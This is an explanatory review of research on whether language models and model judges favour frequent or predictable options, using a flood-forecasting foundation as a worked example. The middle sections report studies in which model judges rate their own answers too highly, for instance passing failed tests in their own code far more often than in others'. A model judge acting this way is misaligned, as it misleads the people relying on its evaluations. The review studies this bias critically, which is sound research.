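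Once a method becomes standard, people also mention it because it is standard. Textbooks cover it because students will use it at work, and employers use it because their staff learned it from textbooks. Researchers who invent a better method usually compare it with the standard one, so even a paper showing that the standard method is worse can add to its mentions.

Copied text makes one piece of evidence look like several, and removing duplicates before training may miss copies that websites have reworded. In the example, a rare method that passes one trial has a 0.80 chance of working. A judge that counted two reports of that trial as two separate trials would put the chance at 0.987.

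A method can become common because it is easy to use. A flood method with free software and a clear manual will attract more users, who will post more questions about it, even if its forecasts are no better than a rival's. Ease of use is part of the method's merit if the foundation's own staff have to run it, but it is not evidence that the forecasts are accurate.

Publicity can make a name common without changing the thing it names. Goldstein and Gigerenzer note that a company may advertise a product instead of improving it. Their example is Benetton, a clothing company whose advertisements used shocking images unrelated to its clothes. The man behind the campaign reported that it made Benetton one of the five best-known brand names in the world.

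Unreported failures are perhaps the most troublesome, because they also distort the direct evidence. If a useless method passes 5% of trials by luck and people try it a hundred times, it will pass about five times. If they publish only the successes, readers will see five good results and no bad ones. A useless method tried ten times will probably have no successes to publish. The more popular method looks better because more people tried it. Published successes are then much weaker evidence than the passed trials in the example, and a judge that took them at face value would make the same mistake as one that counted mentions.

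A judge that knows why a method is common can allow for this, as people do with Chernobyl. Language models may be able to do this too, since documents that mention a method often show whether people chose it for its results, its age or its free software. The frequency effect would be a failure to allow for these reasons.

### Chance of success and the value of trying

A judge can be right about which method is more likely to work and still give poor advice about which one to try. Suppose the foundation already uses a common method that reliably prevents $10 million of flood damage a year. A neglected method has an 18% chance of preventing $30 million a year and otherwise prevents nothing. Its expected benefit is $5.4 million a year, so the common method is the better choice for a single year.

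But suppose that the foundation is planning for ten years, and that one year is enough to find out whether the neglected method works. Staying with the common method would prevent $100 million of damage. Trying the neglected method for a year and then keeping whichever method is better would prevent an expected

5.4 + 9 × (0.18 × 30 + 0.82 × 10) = 127.8 million dollars.

The experiment will probably fail, but a failure loses one year's benefit, while a success brings gains for nine more years. With these figures, the neglected method is worth trying if the foundation is planning for at least three years. The case would be weaker if a trial took longer to produce a clear result. If a bad forecast could lead to deaths, the foundation would do better to run the new method alongside the old one until there was good evidence that the new one worked.

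The value of trying something neglected also depends on what everyone else is doing. Suppose neither method has been proven, so the common one again has a 0.56 chance of working and the rare one 0.18, and ten foundations ask the same model for advice. If all ten fund the common method, there is a 44% chance that none of them has a method that works. If one funds the rare method instead, this falls to 36%, assuming the two methods succeed or fail independently. The common method is still the better bet for any single foundation, but giving all ten the same advice leaves them worse off as a group.

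Advice to favor common methods could weaken the evidence it relies on. If people fund only methods that are already common, they will write more about those methods, and later models may learn from that text. Good methods that start out rare would have fewer chances to show that they work, so being rare would become a weaker sign that a method is bad.

Researchers who ask a model which method to fund are asking partly about the value of experimenting, and a good adviser might recommend the neglected method while thinking it less likely to work. Researchers can more easily tell whether training-data frequency has distorted the model's estimates if they ask separately how likely each method is to work and how much it would yield if it did.

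## Counted frequency compared with what models prefer

To tell whether a model favours common things, researchers need to know how common those things are in its training data. Most developers keep that data private, so researchers have done much of the counting on a few open collections of text. Some early studies counted how often particular numbers appeared, to explain why models got some sums right and others wrong.

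### Common things and correct answers

Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, counted how often whole numbers appear in the Pile, an 800-gigabyte collection of English text, and tested three models trained on it. For multiplication, they paired first numbers below 100 with second numbers from 1 to 50. They compared accuracy on problems using the most frequent tenth of the first numbers with accuracy on problems using the least frequent tenth. With two worked examples in the prompt, the largest model, GPT-J-6B, got 35.9% of the multiplication problems right, and its accuracy was 77.6 percentage points higher for the most frequent numbers than for the least frequent. On addition problems, it got 88.2% right, and the gap was 16.8 points.

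Even the "least frequent" numbers appear millions of times in the Pile. The correlation also doesn't establish that frequency caused the gap, because common numbers are often small or round and so easier to multiply. The gap was very small once the model could do a task almost perfectly, as it did when given eight worked examples of converting decades to years, which only requires adding a zero.

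Other researchers repeated the arithmetic tests in 2023 on Pythia, a family of models of different sizes all trained on the same text in the same order. Models with fewer than a billion parameters did badly at arithmetic no matter how common the numbers were. The link between frequency and accuracy appeared in the larger models, and in multiplication the accuracy gap between common and rare numbers widened as training went on.

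Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, found evidence that models don't do arithmetic by recalling sums from their training data, although the results above might suggest that they do. They estimated how much each of 5 million training documents had raised or lowered the probability of two models' answers to 40 factual and 40 mathematical questions. The 500 most influential documents contained the answer to 55% of the factual questions for the smaller model and 30% for the larger. They almost never contained the answer to a mathematical question, even when it was elsewhere in the 5 million. Documents that influenced the answer to one mathematical question tended to influence the answers to others of the same type, and many of them showed how to solve such problems with different numbers.

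So a model can learn a procedure from many documents and apply it to numbers that rarely appear together in its training data. This is consistent with the earlier finding, because Ruis and colleagues only used types of problem that their models solved at least 80% of the time, while GPT-J-6B failed at most multiplications. Models may well depend on familiar numbers until they have learned the procedure. Some dependence on common text lasts longer. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?* (2024) found that OpenAI's o1, an early model trained specifically to reason, was still more accurate when the right answer was a probable piece of text. Task frequency affected o1 less than it affected earlier models.

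A model comparing two flood-forecasting methods might apply a general procedure for assessing forecasts, learned from documents about many methods, or it might recall what it has read about these two. How often each method's name appeared in the training data should matter more if the model relies on recall.

More recent work has changed the training data instead of only counting it. Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, measured how well a collection of text matches a test by

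mismatch = −Σ Q(w) · log₂ P(w),

where Q(w) is the share of the test's words that are the word w, and P(w) is the share in the training text. The mismatch is low when the words that are common in the test are also common in the training text. The researchers ranked the documents in a large web collection by how much they helped the match with seven tests, kept different shares of the ranking, and trained a new model on the same amount of text each time. Accuracy on the seven tests rose by about 14 percentage points for each bit of mismatch removed, while accuracy on four other tests showed no trend. The choice of documents clearly caused the improvement. But documents that share a test's words also tend to share its subject matter, so word frequency may not be what helped.

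All of this concerns accuracy, which is different from preference. A model that multiplies 24 more reliably than 23 need not favour 24, and a model that can describe a common flood method accurately might also describe its faults accurately.

### Making one association more frequent

*When the Wrong Key Wins* (Tong, Bai and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to examining preference, because it studies how models choose between two candidates. In one example, a model had to decide whether a musician was Eric Clapton or Rod Stewart. The prompt says that the musician recorded for Warner Bros., which fits both, and was never associated with the All-Stars, which rules out Clapton. The model chose Clapton anyway, possibly because its training data linked Clapton more strongly than Stewart to the record label.

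Tong and colleagues propose that the odds between two answers depend on how common each association was in training, multiplied by how well the prompt fits it. This has the same form as Bayes' rule, and giving some weight to the more common association can be sensible. In the Clapton case it is an error, because the prompt excludes him, so frequency should not matter.

To test whether frequency has this influence, the researchers invented 50 pairs of people and trained three existing models further on text about them. The two people in each pair shared four facts. The researchers varied how often one of these facts appeared with one person, and reversed the imbalance for the other person. They measured how far mentioning a fact moved the model towards the person that fact had appeared with more often, using the difference in average log-probability between the two names. As they increased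 the imbalance from none to its maximum, this measure rose from 0.028 to 0.232 in Qwen2.5, from 0.002 to 0.064 in Llama-3.2 and from 0.013 to 0.564 in Ministral-3.

The researchers set the frequencies themselves, so the result is good evidence of causation. The effect was much weaker in Llama than in Ministral, so the size of such effects may depend heavily on the model. The mirrored design also limits what the result shows about frequency, because it was meant to strengthen the link between a person and a fact, not to make one person more common overall. If the result carries over to methods, repeating that a flood method is reliable would strengthen the link between the method and reliability. The experiment doesn't show whether repeating only the method's name would make a model choose it.

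### Judgements of popularity

Mozafari and colleagues also compared exposure with models' judgements for the 2,000 entities whose mentions they counted in Olmo's training data. They started with 5,000 entities of each of five types, drawn at random from Wikidata, a public database. Comparing every pair would have taken hundreds of millions of prompts, so they kept only the 200 rarest and 200 most common of each type, which still required about 4.8 million prompts.

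The researchers prompted two Olmo models, with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, in two ways. In the direct method, the model rated an entity's popularity from 0 to 1,000, and the researchers averaged three attempts. In the pairwise method, the model chose the more popular of two entities and briefly justified its choice. The researchers took the majority choice from three attempts and ranked the entities with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical method that gives each item a strength based on which others it beats.

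The table shows the correlation between each ranking and the ranking by exposure, averaged over the five types. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings have the same order, and 0 means they have no relation.

| Ranking compared with exposure | All entities | Rarest | Most common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia page views | 0.76 | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| 7B model, direct scores | 0.61 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| 7B model, pairwise | 0.74 | 0.28 | 0.45 |
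| 32B model, direct scores | 0.75 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| 32B model, pairwise | 0.80 | 0.31 | 0.51 |

The correlations for all entities are inflated because the researchers left out everything between the most common and the rarest entities. A judge that always ranked the common half above the rare half, but ordered the entities within each half at random, would already have a correlation with exposure of about 0.75. The other two columns are therefore more informative. They show that the pairwise rankings followed exposure moderately well among the most common entities and weakly among the rarest.

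Pairwise comparisons showed the relation with exposure more clearly than direct scores did, for both models and in every column. An experiment that used only direct scores could therefore miss part of a frequency effect.

Among the rarest entities, the correlation between page views and exposure was about zero for people and places and 0.27 for products. The larger model's pairwise rankings correlated more strongly with exposure, at 0.24 for places and 0.48 for products. The correlation for people was 0.14, which could be chance. So the models seem to hold some information about how often rare names appeared in training that page views do not capture.

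Mozafari and colleagues conclude that the models' judgements follow exposure more closely than they follow Wikipedia page views. Their published correlations do not quite establish this, because they compare each measure with exposure but never compare the models' judgements with page views. The larger model's pairwise ranking correlates more strongly with exposure than page views do, but it might correlate just as strongly with page views.

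A more basic limit is that exposure is a reasonable guide to popularity, especially for a model that can't look up Wikipedia's traffic records when it answers. To show that a model relies on exposure too much, researchers would need a trustworthy measure of popularity and entities whose popularity is much higher or lower than their exposure suggests. Exposure and page views diverge most among the rarest entities, but page views for those entities are probably too noisy to show which ranking is right.

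The larger of the two models followed exposure more closely, which again may simply mean that it was better at estimating popularity. *The Frequency Confound in Language-Model Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty* (2026) found that larger models depend on frequency less in a different task. It compared words' overall frequency with how surprising they were to models in context. The relation was strongest very early in training and weaker in larger models. This is likely because larger and better-trained models make more use of the surrounding words. The two findings are compatible if larger models estimate frequency more accurately but rely on it less when they have better information.

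### How reward models score common words

Reward models are closer to preference because developers train them to predict which answers people will prefer. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) gave ten reward models the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each model score every token in its vocabulary as the answer. The vocabularies contained about 256,000 tokens for the models built on Google's Gemma and 128,000 for those built on Meta's Llama. The researchers did the same for "the best thing ever" and "the worst thing ever".

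The researchers compared the scores with a published list of word frequencies in written and spoken English. More common words generally scored higher. This could be partly because positive words may be more common in English than negative ones and are better answers to a question about the best thing ever, so the researchers repeated the analysis, adjusting for sentiment (how positive or negative a word is). The table gives the number of models, out of ten, in which more common words scored significantly higher.

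| Prompt | Without the adjustment | With the adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Best thing ever | 10 | 2 |
| Greatest thing ever | 8 | 5 |
| Worst thing ever | 7 | 8 |

The "worst thing" prompt is the most informative because good answers to it are negative words. If negative words are rarer, a preference for good answers should lower the scores of common words. Seven models favoured common words anyway, and eight did after adjusting for sentiment. For "best", most of the pattern disappeared after the adjustment, which suggests that much of it came from sentiment. But only some words have sentiment ratings, so the adjustment probably also left fewer words to analyse, and this alone could make a real effect harder to detect.

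This is some of the better evidence that models value common things more, but common words may also be better answers. Most people would probably agree that "war" is a more sensible choice for the worst thing ever than "perfidy", even if the two words had the same sentiment rating, because such ratings measure how negative a word is, not how bad the thing it names is. To rule out this explanation, researchers would need to have people rank the answers and check whether models favour common words more than people do. Frequency also did not fully determine the scores, since one model put "sonder", an obscure word coined in 2012, among its highest-scoring answers to the "greatest thing" prompt.

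The word list also only approximates exposure, because its frequencies do not come from the models' training data. This is probably a minor problem for ordinary words, since *The Frequency Confound in Language-Model Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty* got similar results whether it estimated word frequencies from a small or a large amount of text. It would be a bigger problem for the names of specialised methods, which may be missing from a general list.

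Christian and colleagues compare their result to the mere-exposure effect in people. They suggest that habits from pretraining carry over into reward models, which developers usually make by training an existing language model further. A follow-up, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), supports the idea that such carry-over happens. They built reward models from a Llama model and a Gemma model, using the same preference data and settings. The Llama version gave relatively higher scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success", and the Gemma version to words about relationships, such as "love". The word probabilities of the original Llama and Gemma models differed in the same way before any post-training.

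More preference data reduced the difference, but removing most of it took about 100,000 pairs of answers. Even with that much data, reward models built on a third model, Qwen, remained different from those built on Llama and Gemma. So a preference acquired in pretraining can persist through a lot of later training. But the follow-up did not count how often words about achievement or relationships appeared in the training data of Llama or Gemma, so it does not show that frequency caused the preference. The preference for common words in the earlier experiment could also have come from human raters who like typical text.

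### Baby names and numbers

The most direct evidence that models don't simply prefer common things comes from choices with no right answer. In *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026) had five models choose between first names. They made 200 pairs from the 100 most common female and 100 most common male names in the 2020 US census. Each model saw every pair in both orders with each of 50 wordings, such as "Which of the two names do you find more appealing?" This gave 20,000 choices per model.

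The name with the higher census count won between 45% and 52% of the time, depending on the model, so the models showed no clear preference for it. The name that was more common among babies born in 2020 won between 65% and 75% of the time, while the name that was more common among babies born in 1960 won only 34% to 42% of the time.

These measures can differ because a census counts everyone alive, not only babies. The five most common first names in the US population in 2020 were Michael, John, James, David and Robert, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *List of Top 15 Last Names in the United States Has Changed* (2026). Few of the most common names in the population were also among the most common for babies born that year.

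Blumer and colleagues did not count the names in any training data, but the census is probably the better guide to how often models saw each name. Names like John and Robert have appeared in books, news and records for centuries, while many names now popular for babies were uncommon until recently. If models simply preferred the names they had seen most, names with high census counts should have won more often, and names from 1960 should not have lost so badly.

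Recent popularity also mattered when the researchers matched pairs of names as closely as they could on other features, such as length and share of vowels. In these pairs, recent popularity raised a name's chance of winning by 25 to 36 percentage points. The models may just have learned which names people currently like, which is a reasonable basis for choosing one.

This is still weak evidence against the frequency effect in general. All 200 names are very common, and the effect might only appear when one option is much rarer than the other, as with the flood methods. But Razeghi and colleagues found large gaps in accuracy between numbers that had all appeared millions of times, so frequency can have a visible effect even among common items.

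The census count may also measure the wrong thing. Documents that discuss names as options, such as lists of suggestions for new parents, probably feature recent names more than old ones. A model's training data could contain "John" far more often overall but recent names more often as recommendations. If so, exposure to recommendations might still explain the result. For a flood method, the matching count would be the number of documents that recommend it, which could be small even if many documents mention it.

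Claude Haiku 4.5 chose whichever name came first 82% of the time. Every pair appeared in both orders, so this did not favour any name, but it pulled the model's other win rates towards 50%. Its preference for recent names, at 65%, was among the weakest of the five models, and the order effect may make it look weaker than it is.

When the same models chose between numbers from 0 to 999, they seem to have preferred the less frequent ones. They chose the larger number between 70% and 79% of the time, although small numbers are generally more common in text. Shao, Lu and Yang (2025), in *Benford's Curse*, found the opposite tendency in calculations. Small digits were much more common than large ones in the training data of an earlier Olmo model, and six open models produced too many small digits when given calculations whose correct answers contained all ten digits equally often. In Mistral-7B's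 answers, the digit 1 often made up more than 12% of the digits instead of 10%. When that model made a mistake, the first wrong digit was even more likely to be small. Disabling a few of the internal units that favoured particular digits corrected some of the errors.

The two experiments suggest that what a model tends to write when unsure can differ from what it chooses when asked for its preference, although they used different models, and one examined digits inside answers while the other offered whole numbers as options. "Larger" often means "better" in ordinary language, and that association may outweigh frequency. A model might therefore suggest the common flood method first when asked for ideas, but rate the rarer one higher when comparing them.

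## Why model judges may favour predictable text

A model judge usually reads a description of a method and not just its name, so the wording can affect the verdict. If judges overrate predictable text, and common methods tend to have predictable descriptions, then common methods would get higher ratings even from a judge with no preference for the methods themselves. Most of the relevant studies have tested only whether judges favour predictable text. Early studies found that they did, but later findings are less straightforward.

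### The early evidence

The term "familiarity bias" comes from Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024), in *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*. They used 16 machine-written summaries of each of 100 news articles. Human experts had already rated the summaries for qualities such as coherence, and GPT-4 rated them too. The researchers then grouped the summaries by rating and calculated the average perplexity of each group and of its source articles, using the older GPT-3 as a stand-in for GPT-4. The table shows the results for coherence, on which GPT-4 never gave the lowest rating.

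| Coherence rating | Summaries, GPT-4's ratings | Summaries, experts' ratings | Articles, GPT-4's ratings | Articles, experts' ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.15 | 6.80 | 8.32 | 7.67 |
| 3 | 7.60 | 6.58 | 8.09 | 7.73 |
| 4 | 6.44 | 6.37 | 7.72 | 7.81 |
| 5 | 5.34 | 6.36 | 6.51 | 7.63 |

The summaries that experts rated highly were slightly more predictable than the ones they rated poorly. The difference was much larger for GPT-4's ratings. The columns for the articles matter more, because a judge of summaries should not be rating the article. The experts' ratings had almost no relation to how predictable the article was, but GPT-4 gave higher ratings to summaries of more predictable articles.

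Comparing averages this way can exaggerate the difference between judges. If GPT-4 gave its top rating to fewer summaries than the experts did, its top group would be more select, and the group's perplexity would be further from the average even if predictability affected both sets of ratings equally. This matters less for the articles, where the experts' ratings show no trend with perplexity.

A few months later, *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2025; first appeared in 2024) connected predictability with self-preference, a model's tendency to rate its own answers too highly. The study used 33,000 conversations in which people had compared answers from two different models. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its answer to another model's, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other model's answer. The prompt did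 not tell GPT-4 which answer was its own.

A model's own writing is generally more predictable to it than other models' writing, so a preference for predictable text would look like self-preference. Wataoka and colleagues compared the choices of six open models with people's choices at each level of difference in perplexity. Four of the six favoured the more predictable answer more strongly than people did, as did several newer Llama models. For most of the six, whether one of the answers was the judge's own had little effect when the difference in perplexity was the same. The researchers concluded that self-preference is essentially a preference for familiar text.

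Their study gives some reasons to doubt this explanation. They could not obtain perplexities from GPT-4, the model with the strongest self-preference, so they could not test the explanation on it. One of the four open models, oasst-pythia-12b, assigned lower perplexity to its own answers than to other models' answers but, if anything, underrated them, so something other than predictability must have influenced its choices.

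### What perplexity leaves unexplained

If self-preference is only a preference for predictable text, it should disappear when a judge's own answers are no more predictable than the others. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested this with rubrics, lists of yes-or-no requirements for an answer. On two of their three benchmarks, a program can check every requirement. IFEval contains instructions such as using no commas, and LiveCodeBench contains programming problems with tests that a correct solution passes.

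The researchers counted how often a judge wrongly passed answers on requirements they had failed. They divided this error rate for the judge's own answers by its average error rate for answers from unrelated models, so a ratio above 1 indicates self-preference. GPT-5 had the highest ratio, 20, on LiveCodeBench, where it wrongly passed 38% of the failed tests in its own programs and 1.9% of those in programs by unrelated models. A strong programmer's mistakes may be harder to spot, so the researchers also compared GPT-5 with each of three similarly capable models, using only tests that both models' programs had failed. GPT-5 was still 5 to 12 times as likely to pass its own failures as the other model's.

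To control for predictability, Pombal and colleagues took nine judges whose perplexities they could calculate and divided the answers each one judged into quarters by perplexity. Few of a judge's own answers were outside the most predictable quarter, so only that quarter gives a reliable comparison. In it, the self-preference ratio was 1.48 on LiveCodeBench (code), 1.03 on HealthBench (medical conversations) and 0.94 on IFEval (simple instructions). So when answers were similarly predictable, judges still clearly favoured their own for code, but barely for medical advice and not at all for simple instructions. The matching is rough, because a judge's own answers could still be the most predictable ones within the quarter.

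On LiveCodeBench, whether a judge recognised an answer as its own separated the cases better. When researchers asked the judges to identify their own answers, the ratio was 1.88 for those they correctly identified and 0.72 for those they did not. This is evidence that predictability does not fully explain self-preference, though judges could also favour predictable answers for a separate reason.

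In *Fairness or Fluency?*, judges chose between a right and a wrong answer to a question, one in English and the other in another language. When the question was in English, they usually favoured the English answer. English text tends to be more predictable to models than text in languages they have seen less of, which could explain the preference. But for M-Prometheus, a judge model built for many languages, the correlation between an answer's relative perplexity and the strength of the judge's preference was only about −0.3 to −0.4, so predictability accounts for about 9% to 16% of the variation in preference.

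Adding the answers' languages to the statistical model explained more of the variation. The improvement was largest for languages with little text online, such as Yoruba, and small for Chinese. Some of this improvement may be due to measurement error, since noise in the perplexity figures would make predictability look less important than it is. GPT-4.1 rewrote each answer in the judge's own style before perplexity was calculated, and the rewrites could not all be checked by hand.

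The remaining preference for English might also result from frequency, since training data contains far more English than Yoruba. But factors other than the amount of text also affect how judges handle a language. When both answers were in the same language, the judges were more accurate in Italian than in Japanese or Chinese, even though Japanese and Chinese are more common on the web.

### How human raters could pass on the preference

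One explanation for familiarity bias is that models learn it from people. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that human raters prefer typical text, for reasons such as mere exposure and ease of processing, and that post-training turns this preference into a narrower range of answers. They assume that the reward for an answer y to a prompt x is

r(x, y) = v(x, y) + α · ln p(y | x),

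where v is the answer's true value and p is the probability that the base model, the model before post-training, gives to the answer. The number α measures typicality bias. If it is zero, raters reward only true value. If it is positive, they give a more typical answer a higher reward than an equally good but less typical one. (The full equation also has a noise term, but it is the same for every answer to a prompt and cancels out.)

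Post-training tries to raise the average reward, but developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the base model. The number β sets the size of this penalty. Mathematicians can solve this problem exactly, and the best possible model gives each answer the probability

q(y | x) = p(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z,

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Putting the first equation into the second produces the factor exp((α/β) · ln p), which is just p raised to the power α/β. Multiplying that by the p already there gives

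q(y | x) ∝ p(y | x)^(1 + α/β) · exp( v(x, y) / β ).

Without typicality bias, the exponent is 1, and answers of equal value keep their relative probabilities from the base model. The bias raises the exponent above 1, so training makes the likelier of these answers even more likely.

Suppose the foundation asks a model to name a flood-forecasting method, and three methods are equally good. The base model names them with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If α and β are equal, the exponent is 2, so post-training squares these probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1, giving 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. The model is now 36 times as likely to name the most common method as the rarest, up from six times before post-training.

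In this account, the reward model is a judge with familiarity bias, because its score includes the term α · ln p. This would fit Christian and colleagues' finding that reward models generally score common words higher. But the derivation describes what the finished assistant writes. Judging is a different task, so the derivation doesn't show how the assistant will behave when someone uses it as a judge.

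To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a collection of answers that people had rated separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, and tested whether people rated the answer to which a base model assigned a higher probability as more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, each with a standard error of about 0.07. An answer that was more predictable than the other by one standard deviation had about a 59% chance of being rated more helpful, rather than 50%.

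Such a result would be very unlikely if there were no real relation, but the relation may not be a bias. A clear and complete answer can be more helpful than a muddled one that is equally correct, and clear writing may also be more predictable. The estimate of α would then include some reward for good writing. In four other preference datasets, the preferred answer was the more probable one 54% to 62% of the time, but those comparisons did not control for quality at all, and GPT-4 supplied the preferences in one of the datasets.

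The fitted values also cannot be used directly in the exponent. The fitted α applies to the average log-probability per token, while the derivation uses the total for the whole answer. For a 100-token answer, an α of 0.57 on the average is equivalent to only 0.0057 on the total. If β were 0.1, the exponent would be about 1.06, not 6.7. Even an exponent this small can matter, because long answers can differ enormously in total probability. The fit does not establish the size of the effect in any real model, which depends on β and the length of the answers.

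Preference data cannot be the whole cause of the narrowing either. In a test with poems, the researchers measured how much a model's answers to the same prompt differed in meaning, on a scale where 100% is the most varied. The base version of a 70-billion-parameter model scored 45.4%. The score fell to 20.8% after training on example answers, and then to 10.8% after training on preferences. About 70% of the fall therefore came before any training on preferences.

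### Asking for several answers with probabilities

Zhang and colleagues propose verbalized sampling, a remedy that needs no further training. The user asks for five jokes about coffee, each with its probability, instead of one joke. If post-training has pushed the model towards the most typical response to any prompt, it will answer a request for one joke with the best-known one. When the request is for a set of jokes with probabilities, the most typical response should be a varied set, with probabilities similar to those of the base model.

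In creative writing, this made answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as asking directly. On a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), people's ratings rose from 1.90 under direct prompting to 2.39 under the new method for pairs of poems, and from 1.83 to 3.01 for pairs of jokes. Most of the gain for jokes came from asking for several at once, since requests for five jokes without probabilities already scored 2.93. Larger models benefited more, while smaller ones sometimes wrote worse answers.

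A test with US state names shows how this remedy might affect common and rare methods. When researchers asked models directly for a state, the models mostly gave a few names, such as California and Texas. When asked for states with probabilities, Claude 4 Sonnet gave probabilities that closely matched how often each name occurs in RedPajama, a large open collection of training text. The remedy seems to undo the exaggeration and bring the model's answers back to roughly the frequencies in its training data.

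This would be useful to a foundation that wants to hear about rarer flood methods, because the model would suggest them more often. It would not correct a judge's ratings. The probability beside each method would describe how likely the model is to mention it, so a user who read it as the method's chance of success would be mistaken.

### Judges at each stage of training

If post-training makes models write more predictably, it might also make them reward predictable writing. Nik Khah and Bahreini tested this in *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (September 2026) and found little sign of it. They used two families of open models with 7 billion parameters, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, whose developers released a version from each stage of training. Both families include a base model, a version trained on example answers and a version trained on preferences. OLMo-2 also has a final version trained by reinforcement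 learning.

Every version wrote 20 very short stories for each of ten prompts. The researchers measured how predictable the stories were to the other family's base model, using the average surprise per token (the natural logarithm of perplexity). After post-training, OLMo-2's stories were 7% to 9% less surprising and Zephyr's were 24% to 25% less surprising. In both families, nearly all the change came from training on example answers.

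Every version then judged 200 pairs of stories written by the other family. A base model can't reliably follow instructions, so the researchers wrote a prompt that ended just before the verdict and read off the probabilities of "A" and "B" as the next token. They averaged the results over both orders of each pair. The table shows their estimate of how many percentage points a story's chance of being chosen as the better one changes when its average surprise rises by 1, after adjusting for length. A negative number means the judge favoured predictable stories.

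| Version of the judge | OLMo-2 | Zephyr |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | −5.7 | +2.4 |
| After example answers | −4.8 | +2.3 |
| After preference training | −6.4 | +7.6 |
| After reinforcement learning | −6.9 | no such version |

If training made judges favour predictable writing, the numbers would become clearly more negative down each column. OLMo-2's barely changed, and Zephyr's moved the other way. The two stories in a pair typically differed in surprise by only 0.3 to 0.4, so the estimated increase in preference for the predictable story was less than one percentage point for every trained judge.

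With only ten prompts, the estimates are uncertain, so Nik Khah and Bahreini also calculated how much post-training could have increased the preference for predictable stories. The upper bound, at 95% confidence, was 2.7 points for an average pair and about 5 points for the pairs that differed most in predictability. They decided to calculate these bounds after seeing the results, and warn that they may be too low because there were so few prompts. OLMo-2's base model already favoured the predictable story by about 2.6 points in an average pair, so the data can't rule out that post-training roughly doubled this preference.

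OLMo-2 preferred predictable stories even before post-training, so human raters cannot have taught it that preference. The preference could come from pretraining, or it could be justified, since each pair contained stories from two stages of training, and those from the later stage were generally more predictable and may well have been better. When the researchers adjusted for stage, several estimates changed sign. They therefore claim only that they did not detect the predicted growth, and draw no conclusion about whether judges favour or disfavour predictable stories.

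The result also depends on which model is used to measure predictability. The researchers always used base models, but for each family's final post-trained model, its own family's later stories were increasingly predictable. A trained judge might favour text that has become predictable to itself without favouring text that is predictable to a base model. Wataoka and colleagues used the judge's own perplexity, which may partly explain why they found a stronger relation. The two studies also addressed different questions, since a finished model can favour predictable text more than people do even if post-training did not increase that preference.

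The experiment is also limited because its models are small by current standards and its only texts were very short stories, some of which stopped mid-sentence because of a length limit. No judge read stories written by models from its own family, so the experiment did not test self-preference.

The wording of the question made a large difference. To check that the judges could do the task, the researchers also showed them stories next to copies with the words in random order. When asked which text was better, every version chose the real story at least 88% of the time. When asked which was more creative, both base models did well, but every trained version failed, and the version of Zephyr trained on example answers chose the scrambled text 87% of the time. A similar check would help anyone who asks a small model which research idea is more "promising".

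### Predictability and quality

A fairer test would use pairs of stories that are equally good but differ in predictability. Nik Khah and Bahreini tried to produce such pairs with Zephyr's final version but could not. They first told the model to write a story that it would give a probability below 10%, an instruction similar to one that Zhang and colleagues use. The stories were, if anything, slightly more predictable than usual. The instruction may have failed because the model was small, or because it wrote one story at a time instead of a set of stories with their probabilities.

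Making the model choose its words more randomly produced less predictable stories, but some no longer made sense. In one, a map showed a river that was then described as missing from the map. The researchers also paired ordinary stories that happened to differ in predictability, and some of the less predictable ones had similar faults. They read eight pairs from these two attempts without knowing which story was which, and preferred the more predictable story in six.

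Eight pairs are too few to establish a general rule, but they suggest that judges in the other studies may have preferred predictable text because it made sense. Stureborg and colleagues and Wataoka and colleagues partly allowed for this by comparing model judges with people, who also prefer text that makes sense. The best evidence for a bias is therefore that models favour predictable text more than people do.

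### Common methods and ordinary prose

Even a strong familiarity bias would differ from the frequency effect, because people can describe a rare method in ordinary prose. Most of the tokens in a proposal are not the method's name, so the name has little influence on the proposal's perplexity.

Suppose the foundation's staff write two 100-token descriptions that differ only in the method's name, which appears once and takes up three tokens. The common name has a surprise of 2 per token, the same as the average for the rest of the text, and the rare name has a surprise of 6 per token. The description with the common name then has an average surprise of 2.00 and a perplexity of 7.4, and the one with the rare name has an average surprise of 2.12 and a perplexity of 8.3. If a judge responded to this difference as OLMo-2's final version did with stories, its choice would shift by less than one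 percentage point, and a clumsy sentence or two could easily have a larger effect.

In practice, descriptions of rare and common methods may differ in more than the method's name. A rare method may need unusual technical terms, and its advocates may not have agreed on a standard way to explain it. Familiarity bias could then put the method at a disadvantage. Rewording the description could reduce that disadvantage, even though the method would be just as rare in the training data.

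Even for a single word, frequency doesn't fully determine predictability, because models also use the context. For example, "regularization" is an uncommon word but very easy to predict after "Tikhonov". *The Frequency Confound in Language-Model Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty* found a correlation of only 0.40 to 0.61 between a word's rarity and how surprising it was in its sentence, in the fully trained models it examined.

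A judge could also ignore how predictable the wording is and still favour the common flood method, because it has learned to associate that method's name with success. So the finding that post-training barely changes judges' preferences for predictable stories is only weak evidence against the frequency effect.

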